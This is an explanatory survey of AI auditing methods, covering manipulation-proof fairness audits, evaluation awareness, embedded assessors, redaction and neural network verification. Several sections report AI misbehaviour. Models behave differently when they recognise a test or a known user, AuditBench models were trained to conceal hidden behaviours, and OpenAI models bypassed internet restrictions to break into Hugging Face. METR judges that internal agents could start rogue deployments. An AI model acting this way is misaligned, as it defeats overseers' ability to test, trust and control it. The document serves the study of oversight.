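In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) assume that the company answers honestly during the audit but may replace its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could ask them again. They also assume that the auditor knows the model's family, such as linear formulas, but not the particular model. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the family that fits the recorded answers has a parity gap within ε of the auditor's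 estimate.

Random sampling accurately estimates the current model's gap with on the order of 1/ε² queries, but it does not make the audit manipulation-proof. Yan and Zhang imagine an auditor who has checked a random half of a group of applicants, and a family of models flexible enough to give any pattern of answers about the whole group. The company can then change its answers for everyone in the unchecked half and shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

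They instead choose each query based on earlier answers, to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case. They prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. However, finding the best query is computationally intractable, so they also offer a randomised method that comes close.

The advantage of clever queries disappears for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, keep the same assumptions but let the family contain every possible pattern of answers. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about any other. The distance between the largest and smallest gaps that fit the audit is

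2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀),

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the distance is 1.8, when the most it could be is 2. Only the number of queries from each group matters, so no strategy can beat random sampling. They extend the result to models that can memorise any moderately large set of answers and still be accurate elsewhere, as many modern models can.

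Their experiments on three datasets agree with the theory. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, and more flexible models left more. But the formula describes the worst a company could do, and a company that also wants an accurate model has less freedom to manipulate it. They argue that regulators should get more than black-box access.

Both papers assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and lets the company invent its answers after seeing all the queries. The auditor compares the company's answers with a set of cases whose correct answers are known, and concludes that the company is cheating if too many of them disagree.

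The auditor has to keep those cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always find replies that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects, so a public dataset offers no protection. This defence suits content moderation, where an auditor may have posts that plainly break no rule, but it suits hiring less well because people rarely agree on who should have got an interview.

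In an oblivious audit, proposed in a 2026 paper, the auditor hides the queries instead. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, the company records its answer to each one, and a cryptographic commitment stops the company from changing the answers later. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random subset by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. To be confident of passing by cheating, a company has to falsify answers throughout the large set.

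False answers are easier to catch when there are more of them. The auditor includes some canaries, which are cases whose true answers it already has, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. With *k* canaries in an audit of *n* cases, of which the company falsifies *m*, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

where *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. For the four false answers among 600 CVs, 20 perfectly disguised canaries would catch the provider only about one time in eight.

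In simulated audits, hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little when one group was small. On a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection remained very low even with 50 canaries. The theorem behind the method also shows how many false answers are enough for a company to pass the audit with high probability, and a clever company might need fewer. Each query takes a few seconds or less, but the technique needs a regulator with the power to impose it.

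### Models that recognise a test

Even if the company is honest, the model may behave differently during a test. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and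 Google families, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall.

These figures show what models can do when asked. They do not show that a model raises the question unprompted during a test, or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues also point out that a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from any company's actual traffic. The ratings also depended on which model had written the transcript, enough to change the ranking of the models.

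Other experiments show that recognising a test can change behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* describes one in which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research altered models' written reasoning. Covert behaviour rose when they suppressed reasoning about the situation and fell when they added thoughts about being in an evaluation. Recognising a test may not always improve behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which the size and direction of the change differed between models. A model might behave worse in a simulation because nothing real is at stake.

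Developers look for this problem by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam made such remarks in its developer's safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. The report warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview supports this warning. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card.

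### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also adapt to the person running the test. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published an experiment on this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address into the text the model receives, and supplied it with 280 identities in four equal groups:

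- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from other fields
- ordinary members of the US public

The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to predict its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. It received 100 items per task for each identity.

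The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, the well-known people in AI got predictions that were 1.4 percentage points less confident, ability estimates that were 1.5 points lower, and grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The shifts for the invented colleagues were in the same direction but smaller, so recognising the name mattered as well as the employer.

Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, Claude was suspicious of Askell 7.3 points less often than of ordinary users, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and help fell by 13. Claude refused the well-known AI people outright about as often as it refused everyone else.

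Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full repeat with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again accounted for most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th.

For an auditor, the borderline requests are the most worrying result, because the help the model gave changed, while the other tasks only asked it for numbers. The main runs used the Claude models that had shown some of the largest effects in a pilot, so the average effects may be smaller in other models. Still, an evaluator who logs in with a work account could get different answers than a member of the public would. Repeating part of the audit from ordinary accounts would be an easy precaution.

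Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. In the main runs, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility that it was being tested in 1.5%. In the cross-model comparison, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

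### Sampling real use

One response is to study what the system does for its real users. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article by Krywko in *Scientific American* (September 2026), quotes two researchers who disagree about this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, doesn't trust test environments alone. Chiodo argues that auditors must find a way to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced by random samples of real interactions, because they don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

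Chiodo's approach works better for the CV screener. The screener makes many similar decisions, and a random sample of real ones avoids both unrepresentative inputs and special treatment for the auditor. Some applicants will be wrongly denied an interview before anyone finds the fault, though the employer can reopen their applications.

For the claim about biological weapons, Steinhardt's objection is hard to answer. Even one failure could be unacceptable, and a sample of real use can only find it afterwards, if at all. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a failure, a random sample of 3,000 would miss it 97% of the time. The developer therefore has to provoke the failure before release, in a setting that the model may recognise as a test. Sampling real use also requires the company's records, which an auditor with black-box access cannot see.

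## Audits with access to the model and the company

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, which lets them see a system's answers but not how it works inside, while a company's own staff may see the whole model and its training process. To see more, outsiders usually need the company's consent or a law that requires the company to give them access.

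### What each degree of access adds

A language model produces text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece and then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Someone with black-box access sees only the piece that was picked. Suppose a model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 5,000 times and refuse otherwise. A black-box tester would have to send the request about 15,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen. An auditor who can read the probabilities would see after one query that "Sure" has a probability of 0.0002. If the model reasons before it replies, the auditor has to average over many samples of that reasoning, which reduces the advantage.

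The CV screener's scores are useful in a similar way. If it recommends everyone who scores at least 70 and deducts two points for mentioning a women's sports club, the deduction changes few recommendations, because few CVs are that close to the threshold. An auditor who sees only the recommendations would have to compare a great many pairs of CVs, with and without the mention, to notice the effect, but one who also sees the scores would find it in almost every pair.

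Fine-tuning can help an auditor find out why a model refuses a request. A model may refuse to help with a biological weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to decline. Black-box tests can't distinguish the two, but the difference matters if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends testing versions without safeguards to establish an upper limit on the risk. If a model still does no better than a search engine after auditors have trained it to answer such questions, the developer's claim that it lacks the knowledge is much stronger, though how much stronger depends on how thoroughly the auditors trained it.

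White-box access also gives auditors the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Auditors can use these to investigate whether a model recognises tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe, a small program that predicts from the activations alone whether the model is handling a test or a real request. If the probe consistently does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if all its answers so far have been good. This doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

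Other evidence is in the company's files. An auditor with training logs and records of computing power used can look for training runs that the company didn't mention. The auditor can also compare internal test results with the published ones to see whether the company released only the favourable ones, and rerun a sample of the tests to check that staff did them as described. In the CV-screening provider's files, an auditor might find that the company had measured older women's low scores two versions earlier and released the product anyway.

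Governance records, such as release checklists and minutes, show who approved a release and what they knew at the time. Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedure. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people.

### Whether deeper access finds more faults

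There are strong theoretical reasons to give auditors deeper access, but the experimental support is uneven. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave language models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and then trained the models not to confess them. An AI agent acting as the auditor could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and the researchers counted how often it identified the hidden behaviour.

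On models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% on average with a white-box tool. On models that had learned it from sample conversations, white-box tools made almost no difference. In one hard subset of these, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone. The most successful tools overall were black-box tools that structured the agent's questioning. A skilled human team might get more out of white-box access than this agent did, but this experiment is not evidence that it would.

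Auditors can also misuse internal evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tested a language model that writes audit reports. When the model received only internal evidence about the system, it used that evidence but supported its findings less well. When the researchers shuffled the evidence so that it no longer matched the case, the reports could still look plausible, and the model did not reliably flag the mismatch in its cautionary notes.

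Sometimes an auditor's main problem is not knowing what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits never detected a model's secret loyalty until the researchers told the auditor whom the model favoured, and even then the detection rate rose only modestly. Auditors might learn what to look for from training records, which is a reason to give them access to the company's files as well as the model.

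### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, argues that auditors should assess the company as a whole. An audit can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead people about the company's risks. The paper gives four ways in which this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined.
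- The company changes a filter, a tool or the standing instructions, so that the product no longer matches the one in the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe in combination, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that works through many steps.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not.

An auditor therefore has to examine models and systems, computing hardware and its uses, and how the company makes decisions. The same applies on a smaller scale to the employer, because an auditor could clear the CV-screening model without noticing that recruiters had set a separate filter to reject anyone with a two-year career break.

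### Four levels of assurance

Few audits can be this thorough, so the paper proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of the model, with output probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
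| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
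| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, such as under an agreement between the United States and China. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

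AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. AAL-3 requires a complete account of the company's computing power, cryptographic evidence of how it trained each model, software that monitors changes for years, and auditors paid by someone other than the company they audit. AAL-4 adds logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. The paper suggested that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but it called both dates uncertain.

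### When a conclusion should lapse

An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose auditors find that a frontier model's safeguards block requests for help with weapons when it runs with a particular filter and no internet access. If the developer relaxes the filter or connects the model to the internet, the finding lapses, even though the weights are the same. An expiry date would be a poor substitute, because the system might change the next day or still be unchanged when the date arrives.

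Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and return after a major release or a serious incident. They would use software to monitor the settings that change constantly. At the lower levels, however, auditors see few of those settings themselves, so they depend on the company to report any change that would cancel its own favourable audit result.

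### METR's reviews of company reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done much of the deeper auditing so far. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would help cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the company's alignment tests, which the model's awareness of being tested might have undermined.

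METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor deciding before release does not have that evidence.

The unredacted text can differ from the public one in important ways. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the real figure was above it. METR used numbers in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

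In May 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against countermeasures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

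### Assessors inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface, usually just before release. In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed their internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

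*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluators who work inside the company, typically in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have on-site inspections. The first such exercise with a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. METR reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report.

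In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised assessors employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs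 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their publications.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms vary. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, with limited access to training, evaluations and internal use, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish a list of what it requested and received. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not "employee-like" access.

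| Arrangement | Access | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report (March 2026) | The unredacted report and other material | Anthropic, in the public version of its own report | METR published its review |
| METR's assessment of four companies (May 2026) | The most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning; confidential information on their use and monitoring | Each company, for its own non-public information | METR, without company approval. A company could first withdraw without anyone being told |
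| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic, for security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information | METR. Anthropic has no veto |
| Transluce inside OpenAI (from December 2026) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |

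Critics of the OpenAI programme told NPR that it was too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

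The critics are right that the pilot does not meet the commitment. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, despite welcoming the pilot and the choice of assessors. An employee who has noticed a problem is also less likely to mention it if the company has to know about the conversation.

### Letting auditors in without losing the weights

Every additional person or machine with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them, so a careless audit could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Auditors are also targets themselves, and METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

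Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, identify two difficulties with sharing information. Once people have a copy of information, no technical barrier stops them from passing it on, and the information an auditor needs often comes bundled with information the company wants to protect. For example, an auditor may need only one number computed from a model's weights, but sharing the weights gives the auditor the whole model. Several methods can provide that number without giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

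In a **reading room**, the auditor works on the company's premises, on a device the company monitors, and takes away only what the rules allow. Firms negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms", where a small team studies confidential figures and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

In a **remote query**, the auditor sends an analysis to the company's computers and gets back only the result. An auditor of the CV screener could get average scores by age and sex for a whole year without reading a CV. If a group contains one applicant, its average is that person's score, so the software may have to withhold it or add a small random error. Twitter and Microsoft joined a project with three governments that planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems this way, using a software library called PySyft. But a company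 that runs the query may see what the auditor is looking for, and could substitute a different model.

**Protected computing.** A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. The company puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed result comes out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in production. Some forms of encryption also allow computation on data that stays secret, but they need much more computing or communication.

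All of these protect weights better than ideas, because a visitor can remember an improved training method but not billions of weights. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site assessors to come across such secrets by accident. They suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they take certain jobs elsewhere. Remote queries give away less, but the auditor learns only what they thought to ask about, whereas an assessor in the building can follow up something unexpected.

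### The danger of capture

Assessors who work alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

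Embedded assessors work alongside the people they check, as bank supervisors do, and defenders of the practice cite this similarity. Bank supervisors have legal powers, however, while METR, as Gyges points out, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some safeguards limit financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Auditors could still be influenced by friendship or by a wish to be invited back.

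METR's account of its four-company assessment shows that the second of these is important. To keep good working relationships, METR let companies withdraw silently and challenged redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour. But most of this work did not require assessors to be on site, so keeping them off site would not remove the pressure to preserve good relationships.

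### The power to redact

Chiodo objects just as strongly to redaction, and thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

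METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) was an early test of this kind of audit. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

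METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see. That is a serious limitation, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

One remedy is to give the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body. Public authorities that ask for an unredacted report can currently be refused. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied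 on December 4 that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the redacted information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

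## Formal verification of models and the software around them

In the frontier developer's biological-weapons test, 3,000 refusals in a row did not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, because a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property, called a specification, for every input in a stated range. For a neural network, the proof usually starts from the weights, so most of these methods need white-box access.

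### A small network, worked by hand

Let *f* be the network, *X* a set of inputs and *S* a set of safe outputs. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that *f*(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *X*. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output is outside *S*), or run out of time.

Take a network with two inputs, two internal units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

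*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property to verify is that *y* is at most 0.3. The function max(0, *z*), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when *z* is positive and inactive otherwise.

The method that takes the least computation works out an interval for each quantity in turn. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same goes for *h*₂, which gives an upper limit of 0.4 for *y*. This result is inconclusive because the limit is above 0.3, but no input produces an output of 0.4. *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.4, and *h*₂ reaches it only when *x*₂ is 0.6. The interval calculation ignores that both units use the same *x*₂. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family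 can make "stupid mistakes", though they work well in practice.

An exact method splits each unit into its two cases:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* equals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 |
| inactive | active | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
| active | active | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 0.2 |

Every input falls into one of these rows, so *y* never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds. In the last row, *x*₂ cancels out.

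There is also a compromise between the two methods. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.1. Putting that line in place of both units gives

*y* ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.1 = *x*₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3,

which is just enough to prove the property without splitting anything. If the property were *y* ≤ 0.25, the lines would be too loose and the verifier would have to split *h*₁. With *h*₁ inactive, *y* equals *h*₂, which is at most 0.2, so that branch is finished. Only the other branch needs a second split, which makes three cases instead of four. The best current verifiers work this way on a large scale. They compute line bounds for a whole network on a graphics chip and split units only where the bounds are too loose.

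### Why verification can take exponentially long

Two units have four combinations of cases, and each further unit can double that number. A network with 300 units could have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer method could avoid checking all of them, but probably not for every network. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

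The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle that asks for values of true-or-false variables satisfying a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such unit for each condition, and the total is zero exactly when the values solve the puzzle. A few more units rule out in-between values such as 0.5. A verifier that can determine whether the total ever reaches zero can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

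Most networks that engineers want to verify are easier to check than networks built to encode puzzles. One standard set of problems uses 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems in the set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

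### Randomised smoothing

Much of this research concerns robustness, which means that a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts how researchers found that even the most accurate networks lack it. Altering the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can still change the network's answer.

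For networks too large to verify exactly, randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. It builds a new classifier *g* around the network *f*. To label an image *x*, *g* makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then *g* gives the same label after any change to *x* smaller than

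*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and *f* gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label. By the calculation used earlier for tests without failures, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Then *R* is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by almost 0.69 without changing the label, or could change all 150,528 values in a typical colour image by about 0.0018 each. That is less than half the smallest step in brightness an ordinary image file can record.

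Unlike the sample in the weapons test, this one is random, because the tester generates the noise. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so *f* cannot treat the two groups very differently. A sample around one image can therefore support a guarantee about every nearby image.

The method needs only black-box access, so the size of *f* does not matter. But each answer takes many runs of *f*, and the noise makes *f* less accurate. The guarantee applies only to *g*, so a deployer who runs *f* directly to save money doesn't get it.

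### The annual verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows the progress of exact methods. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with eight teams, one of which withdrew. There were 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. The networks had between 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers).

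α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines line bounds with splitting, won in both years. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems (about 95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026, with 24 regular sets, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 (about 94%). These percentages overstate the tool's general ability, because 1,080 of the problems each year concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives its results on some individual sets.

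| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Sentences with similar numerical codes get the same label | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice suits the positions and speeds of the aircraft | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image leave its label the same | 62.5% | 61.5% |
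| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | The plan stays close to the grid's physical limits | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | As for the vision transformer | 64.5% | 80% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | As for the vision transformer | 100% | 100% |

The problems are not identical in the two years, so the last two columns are only a rough measure of progress. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved all 18 problems on the largest network, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel, but failed to solve more than a third of those on the small vision transformers. A high score can also reflect flaws in the network, because finding a counterexample counts as solving a problem. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, the tool solved 43 of 45 problems in 2025, all by finding counterexamples.

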